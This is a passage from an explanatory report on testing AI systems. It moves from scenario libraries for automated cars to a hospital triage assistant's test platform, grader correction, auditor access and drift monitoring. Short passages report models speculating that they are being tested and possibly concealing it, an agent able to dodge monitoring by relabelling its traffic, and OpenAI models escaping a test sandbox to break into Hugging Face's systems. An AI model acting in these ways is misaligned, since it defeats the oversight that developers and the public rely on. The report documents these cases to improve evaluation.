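Each of these four measures can give a reassuring number for a poor set of tests. If a tester divides each of the cut-in's ranges into ten parts, there are 1,000 cells, and 100 tests cover at most 10% of them. With five parts there are 125 cells, and the same 100 tests might cover 80%. A library without the rarest class of cut-in covers 99.9% of exposure but misses half the failures. Coverage of known hazards is probably the most useful measure for safety, as long as people keep adding to the list.

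Neuron coverage has attracted the most research. *DeepXplore* (2017) recommended it because different tests activate different neurons. In three networks that classify handwritten digits, 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. This shows that neuron coverage can distinguish between test sets, but not that sets with higher coverage reveal more faults.

Later studies, including the two described in the first section, mostly suggest that they don't. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared coverage with the share of images in a test set that were adversarial, meaning altered to fool the network. Five coverage measures showed no moderate or strong positive correlation with that share. A sixth, modelled on the MC/DC rule from aviation, had a correlation of −0.54 in a small experiment with 200 test sets,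 so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), coverage was also a poor guide to a network's robustness. The coverage measures did correlate with each other, so a vendor that reports several of them may provide little more evidence than a vendor that reports one.

Neuron coverage may still help find unusual faults. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that coverage-guided searches are less effective than gradient-based ones. But retraining a network on the cases from the gradient-based searches did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided searches had found, so the two methods seem to find different problems. All these experiments tested networks alone, not whole cars.

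### Three approaches to sharing scenarios

The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI run the Safety Pool Scenario Database, which Warwick staff described at its launch as the largest public repository of its kind. Safety Pool's *FAQ* (2021) gave its size as more than 250,000 scenarios. *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023) repeated that figure and reported that more than 500 organisations had enrolled, though Warwick material mentions only "over 150". The university expects British regulators to use the database when they approve automated cars.

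Users earn credits by contributing scenarios to a shared database and spend them on access to others. Each contribution is scored for originality and validity, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. The credits encourage companies to share, but developers can then tune their cars to the scenarios they see. This risk is reduced because the database stores functional and logical scenarios and leaves the concrete values to the tester (Safety Pool, 2021), so a regulator can pick new values for each examination. New values don't help with scenarios that are missing from the database, so a regulator should probably keep some of its own scenarios private.

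The European Union is connecting existing libraries instead of building one large one. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe SUNRISE, an EU project that developed a single point of access to databases with different structures and formats. Each database usually covers one region or country. A second project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the selected scenarios cover a given domain. It is also adding records that let someone reconstruct a search later, because the databases keep changing and the same search might return different scenarios next year.

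The data subsidiary of the China Automotive Technology and Research Center (CATARC) has collected more than 500,000 km of driving data, according to the subsidiary's entry in ASAM's *Members Profile*. It combines this data with suppliers' data and offers to work with companies that want to adapt their cars to Chinese roads. CATARC has also backed Safety Pool. The distance is hard to compare with Safety Pool's 250,000 scenarios because a long drive on an empty motorway may contain hardly any scenarios worth storing.

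*Research on Autonomous Driving Scenarios Library Based on Real Traffic Data* describes how a company in Beijing extracts scenarios from the city's traffic data, labels them automatically, removes identifying information and assesses their risk. The resulting library consists of challenging situations, so anyone using it to estimate exposure would need separate counts of ordinary traffic.

A worldwide official scenario library looks unlikely for now. UNECE, the UN body that oversees vehicle regulations, has a *Proposal of terms of reference for the task force* on scenario information. It would let the task force develop procedures for sharing information, but not propose a regulatory database or scenarios for use in regulations.

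### When the scenario is a patient

The hospital can build a library for its assistant in much the same way. The operational design domain might be "adult patients, messages in English, text only". A functional scenario would be "a patient has swelling in one leg after sitting through a long journey", and the logical scenario would add ranges for age, days since the journey and number of previous clots. A patient's wording doesn't fit into a range, so the concrete scenario is a whole message, which may mention the leg only in passing, after two paragraphs about a repeat prescription.

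Cases that doctors or language models write for the library may be too tidy and have the wrong mixture of conditions. In Basu and colleagues' triage data, 66% of the physician-written cases contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the real messages. Suppose an assistant catches 90% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other messages. About 95% of its alarms would be correct on the physician-written cases, but only 36% on the real messages, and a nurse might start to ignore them. The hospital can use invented cases to test rare emergencies, but it needs its own archive to work out the exposure.

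The biggest difference from driving is that no formula gives the right answer. Clinicians often disagree, as the physicians in *ER-Reason* did, so an entry should keep each clinician's label instead of only the majority's. If three of five nurses choose "urgent" and two choose "soon", the hospital could accept either label and count only "routine" as a failure. It should set this rule before the test, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever answer the assistant gives.

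Cases without an agreed answer are still useful in pairs. Nurses may disagree about how urgent a swollen calf is, but they would agree that it is no less urgent if the patient is also short of breath. If adding breathlessness changes the assistant's label from "urgent" to "soon", the assistant has made a mistake, whichever label was right for the swollen calf alone.

The correct label for a message can also change. When the hospital revises its guideline on drug rashes, messages that were correctly labeled "routine" may become "urgent", and the assistant's earlier passes on them no longer count. Each entry therefore needs to list the guideline edition its label is based on, so that staff can find the entries to review.

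Leaks are a more serious problem than in driving, because a language model's training data may include published patient cases along with their answers. The hospital can check for this by writing new cases of similar difficulty. If the assistant does much better on the published cases, they were probably in its training data. The hospital's own messages are less likely to have leaked, but each test sends them to the company that runs the model, so the contract should forbid the company from training on them.

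## How testing platforms are built

In one message in the hospital's library, a woman asks for a repeat prescription for her contraceptive pill and adds in her last line that her left calf has been swollen since she flew home on Sunday. The nurses who reviewed the message accepted either "urgent" or "soon", so only "routine" counts as a failure. To test the assistant, the hospital needs a platform that delivers the message, records how the assistant handles it, grades the result and keeps the evidence.

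### One message through the platform

The platform first needs a connection to the assistant. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, with the same tools and filters in place. The hospital would therefore enter the message in a copy of its portal, since sending it straight to the language model would bypass the parser. The copy also has to store earlier messages, or it can't reproduce the case of the patient whose second, calmer message replaces the "urgent" label on his first. It must have no connection to the real appointment system, or the tests will book appointments that real patients need.

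A scenario runner chooses the test cases and fixes the conditions, such as the model version, the edition of the guidelines and the number of repeats. If the assistant correctly labels a message "urgent" in seven runs out of ten but "routine" in the other three, a tester who runs the case once has a 70% chance of missing the error.

During each run, the platform needs substitutes for the services the assistant uses. The simplest option is replay, in which the platform returns the guideline passages that the search found last time. Replay takes little compute and is repeatable, but it works only for searches the assistant has made before. If a developer changes the instructions so that the assistant also searches for "swollen calf", the recording has no results to return. A working copy of the search with a frozen index avoids this problem. To test follow-up questions, the hospital would also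 need a simulated patient, probably another language model.

Instrumentation records the model's intermediate steps. In the three failed runs, the log contains only a search for "repeat contraceptive pill". The other seven also contain a search for "one-sided leg swelling". The missing search might have caused the wrong label, or the model might have skipped it because it had already given the calf symptom little weight. The tester can check by adding the passage that this search returned to the failed runs and seeing whether the label changes.

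With access to activations, the platform could also run a probe to check whether they encoded the swelling. It would have to save only some of the activations, because even the small Qwen model described earlier produces about 0.2 megabytes of them per token. At that rate, 30,000 messages of 500 tokens would take up 3 terabytes. Activations from one layer at the last token of each message would take up about 215 megabytes.

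A simple rule can grade the label by failing any answer of "routine". Judging whether the written reasoning overlooked the calf takes interpretation, so the hospital might use a language model for that. Singapore AISI warns that such judges can be inconsistent between runs and may share the biases of the system they grade. People are more reliable but much slower. The hospital also needs pass marks, and Singapore AISI suggests listing the failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score. If that list includes labelling a possible clot "routine", as it probably should, three failures in ten runs would block the release.

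Finally, an evidence store keeps the results together with the versions that produced them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats test suites, thresholds and grading logic as part of a system's compliance evidence, because decisions to deploy or withdraw a system depend on them. If somebody edits a grading rule so that "routine" passes, the score improves without the assistant getting better, and an auditor needs the old rule to see why the score changed. The assistant's developers need to read about its failures, but they shouldn't have access rights that let them edit the results or see the cases held back for the next test.

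### What it takes to reproduce a failure

Someone who wasn't there should be able to make the failure happen again. For the message about the calf, the minimum record would be:

| Record | In this case |
|---|---|
| Full input | The message and any earlier ones from the same patient |
| Versions | Model, instructions, parser, search index |
| Settings | Sampling settings, and the random seed if the developer's interface accepts one |
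| Tool calls | The search for "repeat contraceptive pill" and the passages it returned |
| Outputs | The model's full text before parsing, and the final label |
| Expected result | "Urgent" or "soon", with the guideline edition behind it |
| Grading | The rule's version and its verdict |
| Frequency | 3 failures in 10 runs |

For a car, the record would also include the simulator's version and the starting position and speed of everything on the road.

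The last row shows how many runs a colleague may need to reproduce the failure. At a failure rate of 30%, nine runs give her a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But three failures in ten runs are also compatible with a true rate of about 7%, and she would then need around 40 runs for the same chance. If she stops after five runs without seeing the failure and reports that the problem has gone away, she may well be wrong.

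Repeating a test also requires the same version of the model. Once the developer retires that version, nobody can repeat the test, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after an update replaces it.

### Checking the simulator

A simulator's errors can make a dangerous system look safe. In the cut-in example, the car braked at 6 m/s² and needed a gap of 13.3 m. If real wet roads allow only 5 m/s², it needs 15 m. At gaps between 13.3 m and 15 m, the car would pass the test in the simulator but collide on a wet road.

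A few braking tests on a track would reveal the simulator's error. Engineers learn more from comparing braking distances than from comparing pass/fail results, because at a gap of 30 m the car passes both in the simulator and on the track, which hides the error. They should also use cases that were not used to tune the simulator.

Comparing verdicts still helps engineers judge how far to trust the simulator as a whole. If they choose 60 of its passes at random, repeat them on the track and see no failures, then by the rule of $3/n$, up to 5% of its passes could still be false. Only more track tests would reduce that 5%, even if engineers simulated another million cut-ins.

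The hospital's simulated patients need a similar check. Singapore AISI recommends having experts review invented test data and comparing it with real user logs. The hospital can also compare how often the assistant misses urgent messages from each source. If it misses 3% of those written by simulated patients and 9% of those in the archive, the simulated patients are too easy, perhaps because they put the main symptom first. Where possible, the hospital should check the nurses' labels against what happened to the patients next, such as an emergency admission within a week, because the labels can be wrong too.

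A language model may also detect that it is in a simulation. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, names four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whose reasoning included speculation about being in a test. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing such speculation. A triage assistant has no obvious reason to behave differently in a test, but using real messages in a faithful copy of the portal makes the simulation harder to detect.

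Even with a good simulator, it is hard to know how well the results apply outside it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Automated graders make two kinds of mistake, and a measured failure rate contains both. Let $\pi$ be the true failure rate, $Se$ the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and $Sp$ its specificity (the share of good answers it passes). The observed rate $q$ is then

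$$q = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Suppose a language model judges whether the assistant overlooked a symptom, and flags 4% of the answers. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 98%, the estimated true rate is

$$\frac{0.04 + 0.98 - 1}{0.80 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.02}{0.78} \approx 2.6\%.$$

In 10,000 answers, that means 400 flags, of which about 205 are real failures and 195 are the judge's mistakes. The judge also misses about 51 real failures, so the corrected failure rate is lower than the observed one. A developer who tried to fix every flagged answer would spend about half the effort on answers that hadn't failed and still leave about a fifth of the real failures in place.

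When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on the specificity, which people must measure by hand. If nurses check 500 good answers and the judge wrongly flagged 10 of them, the estimated specificity is 98%, but the true value could plausibly be between 96.4% and 99%. The true failure rate could then be between about 0.5% and 3.8%. With 5,000 checked answers and the same share of mistakes, the range for the failure rate narrows to between 2% and 3%. Both failure-rate ranges ignore uncertainty about the sensitivity. If the formula gives a negative rate, the assumed specificity is probably too low.

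A better use of the nurses' time is to read all 400 flagged answers and a random sample of the other 9,600. About one in 190 of the unflagged answers contains a failure that the judge missed, so a sample of 1,000 should contain about five such failures. The hospital can then estimate the true failure rate without assuming how accurate the judge is, and it also gets a list of real failures.

The formula also assumes the judge is as accurate on this assistant's answers as on the ones used to measure it. A judge built on the same language model as the assistant may overlook the swollen calf for the same reason the assistant did. Its sensitivity would then be lowest on the failures the hospital most needs to find, so the hospital should measure sensitivity on failures that nurses found in practice. The hospital should also remeasure the judge after every update, because if a new version's specificity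 is one point lower, the assistant's failure rate will appear to rise by about a point.

### Public and industry testing programmes

Several countries already run testing programmes. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026, after a pilot that tested products in use. The Chinese research institute CAICT describes its tests in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. UDN's *創新平台／打造可信任 AI 評測機制 降低導入風險*, a Taiwanese news article, covers a platform at the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI).

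| Programme | Who runs it | What it tests | Access | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Assurance Pilot, Singapore | IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, with over 30 companies | Finished applications in a range of sectors | Outputs, and components when needed | Voluntary testing guidelines |
| AI Safety Benchmark, China | CAICT and an industry alliance, with over 30 organisations | Models, using over a million test items and more than 20 kinds of attack | Mostly outputs | A shared benchmark, but no agreed national method |
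| Automated evaluation, Taiwan | ITRI, guided by the digital ministry | Companies' models, on accuracy, reliability, fairness, privacy and security | Outputs | Over 110 company cases |
| TEF-Health, European Union | Hospitals, universities and laboratories | Medical AI and robots | Depends on the project | Test services for companies |
| AI Airlock, United Kingdom | The medicines regulator, MHRA | Medical AI that raises new regulatory questions | Depends on the project | Lessons about evidence, without approval of the products |

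The Chinese and Taiwanese tests are mostly black-box. Singapore's also look inside the application, but not at the model's activations. IMDA's output tests treat the application as a black box, and its component tests then examine parts such as the document search, filters and standing instructions. This is white-box evaluation in the broad sense, and the hospital could do nearly all of it on its own assistant. IMDA does not set a universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service. It plans to add its recommended tests gradually to Project Moonshot, a free testing toolkit.

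The Taiwanese platform mainly makes testing faster. According to UDN, grading about 300 questions by hand used to take almost two weeks, and the platform now takes 90 minutes because several language models check the answers. But even if a system passes all 300 questions, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Several models can also make the same grading mistake, as the jury in the security experiment often did. UDN doesn't report an error rate for the graders, and companies that use the platform should ask for one.

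CAICT reports that in its own tests, language models hallucinated in over 10% of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in over 30%. It also acknowledges that results from different testers are hard to compare because the testers haven't agreed on methods, datasets or measures, and that medicine and finance lack suitable specialised tests. Some of its industry examples are closer to white-box inspection. In some mines, a scheduling system has to give its confidence and the main features behind each decision, and a set of safety rules then checks the result. Those explanations would need the same faithfulness tests as a reasoning trace.

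CAICT also notes that most Chinese banks run the models they buy on their own premises to protect their data. If the supplier provides readable weights, these banks can record activations without asking anyone. For this reason, a hospital that wants to use probes could consider an open model, even if a licensed one scores slightly higher on output tests.

### Inspecting a model without taking it away

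A developer has good reasons not to hand over a commercial model, since anyone with the weights could copy the product or remove its safeguards. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture even from its output probabilities, as Charnock and colleagues note.

A restricted interface keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The hospital could send labelled messages and the code for a probe, and get back only the probe's scores. It could run only the analyses the interface allows, and it would have to trust that the server was running the model its patients get. The hospital could partly check this by sending the same messages through the ordinary service and comparing the answers. If they differ a lot, the hospital has probably inspected the wrong version.

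The patients' messages need protection too. A secure enclave can process the model and the messages together without revealing either to the other side. Charnock and colleagues think these privacy tools must become more efficient before developers can use them reliably at scale. Enclaves also still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Inspectors can instead examine the model on site. Other industries already use document rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and records of the files each visitor opened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing some information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

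The US agency NTIA warns in *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* that outside researchers may face legal claims for breaking a contract, infringing copyright or getting round a system's protections. Some commenters wanted a safe harbour from such claims. Researchers also need enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would leave little time to follow up a surprising result.

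### Evaluators inside the company

A more ambitious idea is to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts.

In March 2026, one person from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitoring entirely by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. An outsider with black-box access to the model could hardly have found this flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

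The second visit followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

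The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument about timing seems right.

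The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to both visits. METR's discovery at Anthropic is strong evidence of one weakness. If the same person had found nothing in three weeks, that would have been weak evidence that the monitoring worked, because nobody knows how many weaknesses such a visit usually misses. At OpenAI, the evaluators were on site but lacked some of the most useful data. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) similarly asks whether Anthropic's arrangement will lead to meaningful oversight.

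Before evaluators are given access to a system, a separate team could plant faults by disabling some monitors, then count how many the evaluators notice. If they find eight out of ten, a report of no faults in the other monitors is meaningful evidence that those monitors work.

These proposals mostly concern how AI companies use their own models internally, so the hospital won't learn from them whether its assistant recognises a blood clot. The hospital could still learn something about the developer's safeguards if the evaluators are free to publish their findings.

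### Who pays and who may publish

The people with the best access to a system are usually the least independent. In a scheme from the US technology policy group CDT (2025), a company that assesses itself has low independence but can be very thorough because it has direct access to its systems. Embedded evaluators are meant to combine that access with an outsider's judgement, but their independence depends a good deal on their funding and contracts.

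The company under audit often pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, and for standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

A clean inspection result can be much less reliable if the vendor hires several inspectors and chooses which results to publish. In the earlier example, an inspector cleared 20% of the systems that had a hidden shortcut, and a system with a clean result still had a 9% chance of having one. Suppose a vendor hires five such inspectors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only the best result. A system with a shortcut will get at least one clean result 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5$), and a system without one almost always will. A published clean result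 then leaves a 22% chance of a shortcut, even though every inspector did honest work. A hospital should therefore ask how many inspections the vendor commissioned and who decided which results to release.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any removals affect the conclusions. The law may require less. From 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These summaries could leave out details another evaluator would need to check the findings.

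The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better disclosure rules could fix most of these problems. He also argues that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient even if the company pays them nothing, which is harder to fix.

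The hospital can avoid some of these problems by paying for the inspection itself, perhaps jointly with other hospitals that use the same assistant. The contract with the vendor should guarantee access for several years, so that the vendor can't withdraw it after a bad report. It should also let the vendor correct factual errors and remove trade secrets before publication, but not veto the findings.

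## Validation that continues after deployment

An inspection describes the assistant as it was at the time. Six months later the patients, the guidelines and the model may have changed, so the hospital has to keep checking it.

Evaluating a deployed system takes three kinds of work. *Monitoring* tracks signals from the system in use, such as the share of messages a hospital's AI assistant marks urgent. *Validation* checks whether the claims on which the hospital approved the assistant still hold, such as that it misses no more than 2% of emergencies. An *incident investigation* explains a single event, such as a message about a stroke that the assistant marked routine. None of these can replace the others. The share of messages marked urgent can stay constant while the assistant marks the wrong ones, and an investigator can fully explain one missed stroke without learning whether misses have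 become more common.

### What can change

Drift is a change after deployment in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input doesn't. In label shift, some correct answers become more common, as when flu season brings a larger share of urgent messages, but each kind of message reads as it did before. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes.

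The hospital also has to watch for changes in its staff and in the system itself:

| What changes | Example | Where it may show first |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new dementia clinic brings more messages from relatives | Sender, length and language of the messages |
| Meaning of inputs | Reports of serious reactions make a mild rash after a new drug urgent | Expert review, since the messages look the same |
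| Users' habits | Nurses come to trust the labels and leave the routine pile until the next day | Time before a nurse opens each message |
| Retrieved sources | A vendor rebuilds the search index and an old guideline reappears | Edition dates in the log |
| The model | The supplier updates it without changing its name | Answers to a fixed set of messages |

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* warns that monitoring based only on error statistics may give too little weight to the people who work with a system. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices on the US market, of which 43 had been recalled. The most commonly reported problem among the recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected (12 devices), followed by software problems (11).

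### The validation cycle

Each step of the cycle requires a decision, so each step needs a named person to make it and a deputy. Otherwise an alarm on Friday evening may go unanswered until Monday.

| Step | For the assistant | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% of emergencies missed, with a record of the versions tested | Medical director |
| Live signals | Share of urgent labels, nurses' corrections, unreadable labels | Data analyst |
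| Expert review | Nurses label a sample of messages again | Senior triage nurse |
| Alarm | Misses pass a threshold that the hospital set in advance | Data analyst |
| Investigation | Find the fault and the other messages it affects | Patient safety officer |
| New scenario | Add the failed message and variants of it to the library | Library editor |
| Re-test | Run the repaired version on the library and on unused cases | Medical director |
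| Restriction or withdrawal | Send relatives' messages straight to a nurse, or switch the assistant off | Medical director, or the nurse in charge at night |

The nurses who review the sample shouldn't see the assistant's labels. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. As with automated grading, the sample must also include unflagged messages, because language models seem particularly bad at noticing what is missing. In another study the paper cites, eight AI judge designs could barely tell an intact clinical note from the same note with a fact removed.

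The judge can drift too. In one audit of commercial note-writing tools, a change to the judge's instruction alone raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. To find out whether the assistant or the judge has changed, the hospital can have the judge grade a fixed set of old answers that nurses have graded. If its grades differ from last month's, the judge has changed. But this doesn't show how well the judge grades answers for this month's patients, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend pairing the fixed set with fresh clinical review.

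The hospital should know that the alternative works before it switches the assistant off. Without the assistant's labels, nurses have to read messages in order of arrival, and there may be too few nurses to get to an urgent message in time.

### Releasing a new version

If the hospital knows that the model is about to change, it can first do regression testing, running the scenario library on the new version to check that old failures haven't returned. It can also run the new version on last year's messages. If it receives 1,000 messages a week, of which 20 are emergencies, a year's archive contains 1,040 emergencies, enough to detect a doubled miss rate in an afternoon.

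In shadow deployment, the new version labels live messages, but the nurses see only the old version's labels. If the two versions disagree on 30 messages out of 1,000, the nurses need to judge only those 30 to find out which version makes fewer mistakes. This comparison doesn't reveal messages that both versions get wrong or how the nurses would react to the new labels. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists shadow deployment among the pre-approval checks on generative AI that the FDA, the US medical device regulator, is considering.

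A staged release first uses the new version for a small share of patients. If it handles 5% of the messages, it will receive only about four emergencies a month. That might be enough to notice a broken parser but not a doubled miss rate, so the main benefit of a small first stage is that a bad version harms fewer people.

These checks don't help if the supplier updates the model without telling anyone. To detect such a change, the hospital could send the same 200 messages through the live system every night. If random variation usually changes about four labels and 20 change one night, somebody has probably altered the system. The hospital should also have a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates. In August 2026, the FDA asked for ideas on how device makers can detect and respond to such updates, including through contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's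 *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Testing for drift

Archived messages can't show how the patients have changed since deployment, so the hospital has to check new ones. The quickest check is to compare this month's messages with the baseline, using a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test doesn't need correct labels, so the hospital can include every message.

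Such a test can miss the important changes and find trivial ones. It can't detect that the same rash has become urgent. But with 4,000 messages a month, it may well detect that patients now write slightly longer messages, which probably affects nobody. Dolin and colleagues therefore add a second test, which asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \leq \tau, \qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau,$$

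where $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the system's performance before and after. This second test requires correct labels, which are scarce. (Dolin and colleagues leave language models out, on the ground that monitoring is still an unsolved problem even for simpler predictive models.)

The hospital's case shows how slow the second test can be. Suppose it wants to notice if the share of missed emergencies rises from $p_0 = 2\%$ to $p_1 = 4\%$. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of emergencies it must review is about

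$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 390,$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% and 80%. At 20 emergencies a week, this takes some 20 weeks. In that time the assistant would miss about 8 emergencies at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and the hospital would raise the alarm at 13. So a test that works as planned lets about eight extra patients wait before anyone acts.

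Even the 20-week estimate depends on the hospital identifying every emergency. Nurses eventually read every message, so they can record the ones they should have seen sooner. If the hospital relied on a random sample instead, reviewers would have to read about 19,500 messages to find 390 emergencies.

### Sequential monitoring

Testing every week instead of waiting makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the hospital raises the alarm in any week with two or more misses. At the old rate of 2%, this happens by chance in about 6% of weeks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 71% over 20 weeks and 96% over a year. Staff who investigate several false alarms may not take the real one seriously. If the hospital instead retests the running total each week, the chance of a false alarm is lower because successive totals share most of their cases, but it still climbs well above 5%.

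The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated looks. Let $x_k$ be 1 if the assistant missed the $k$-th emergency and 0 if it caught it. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the hospital calculates

$$S_k = \max(0,\ S_{k-1} + x_k - p_0 - \kappa)$$

and raises the alarm when $S_k$ passes a threshold $h$. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which applies the same formula to electricity grids, sets the allowance $\kappa$ to half the smallest rise worth detecting. For the hospital that is 0.01, so each miss adds 0.97 and each catch subtracts 0.03. Occasional misses fade away, since about 32 catches cancel one miss, while misses that come close together add up.

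With a threshold of 4, the hospital would get a false alarm about once every three years and would detect a doubled miss rate after about 14 weeks on average. Some of the improvement over the fixed test's 20 weeks comes from accepting more false alarms, since the fixed test, repeated every 20 weeks, would raise one only about every eight years. The advantage is larger for sudden failures. If a new parser made the assistant miss 20% of emergencies, the alarm would go off after five misses, in little more than a week.

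Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with an artificial shift halfway through each of 48 runs. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also reduced the number of shifts detected from 41 to 38 and raised the median delay from zero to two monitoring periods.

Always-valid tests limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. A simple one for the hospital starts with the number 1, doubles it for each miss, multiplies it by 0.98 for each catch, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 4% miss rate divided by its probability at a 2% miss rate. If the miss rate is still 2%, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the staff look. If the rate is 4% from the start, the number reaches 20 after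 about 20 weeks on average.

This test works well after a known change, such as a model update, but poorly for drift that could begin at any time. After a good year the number would typically have shrunk to about 1/700, and a doubled miss rate would then take more than another year to raise it to 20. A CUSUM never falls below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay detection in this way.

Medicine has used similar methods before. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention CUSUM charts that adjust for how ill each patient was, and a sequential test that researchers applied retrospectively to deaths in the Bristol and Shipman scandals in Britain. They propose using both to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. But a hospital that charts many signals has to make each alarm harder to trigger. Fifty signals that each give a false alarm once in three years would together give one about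 every three weeks.

### Whether internal signals could warn earlier

Internal signals are attractive because the hospital can use them without knowing the right answers. If the developer allowed it, a probe could check the activations for all 1,000 messages a week instead of 20, which should give a much earlier warning.

A gradual rise in misses is hard to detect from a probe's flags. Suppose a probe catches 80% of missed emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If the miss rate doubles, missed emergencies rise from 0.4 to 0.8 a week, but flags rise only from about 10.1 to 10.4. Detecting that rise from the flags alone, with the same error rates as before, would take nearly 12 years.

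The flags are far more useful if a nurse reads them. Reading ten extra messages a week is very little work, and she would find four out of five missed emergencies before those patients had waited long. Basu and colleagues suggested something close to this after their attempts to correct a triage model failed. A probe this good would help patients even if it never detected drift.

Internal signals should be better at detecting wholesale changes. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the system's past inputs, often by measuring how far their activations are from the usual ones. It might detect a new message template, or a clinic whose patients write in another language, within days. In 2024, Kore and colleagues tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19 and found that a classifier's performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs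 had changed. A hospital that watched only performance could therefore miss a change in its patients. But the detectors' success depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients they came from. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that combined the two approaches, using CUSUM to track the statistical distance between batches of audio recordings in a COVID-19 test.

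The detector flags unfamiliar messages, which the assistant may still handle correctly, and can miss familiar ones that it gets wrong. For example, it would flag questions about a new car park but miss a familiar description of a rash that has just become urgent.

Probes also have to keep working through the changes they are meant to detect. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes for detecting misuse of the Gemini model performed poorly when inputs were much longer than those used in training. They changed the design and widened the training data, and Google has since put probes into use. This shows that probes can run in a large commercial service, though detecting misuse is a different task from noticing that a triage assistant has got worse. A supplier's update may also make a probe useless without anyone noticing, because the new model may encode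 the same information differently from the model the probe was trained on. For now, internal signals look useful alongside expert review, but relying on them instead of it looks risky.

### How much monitoring happens

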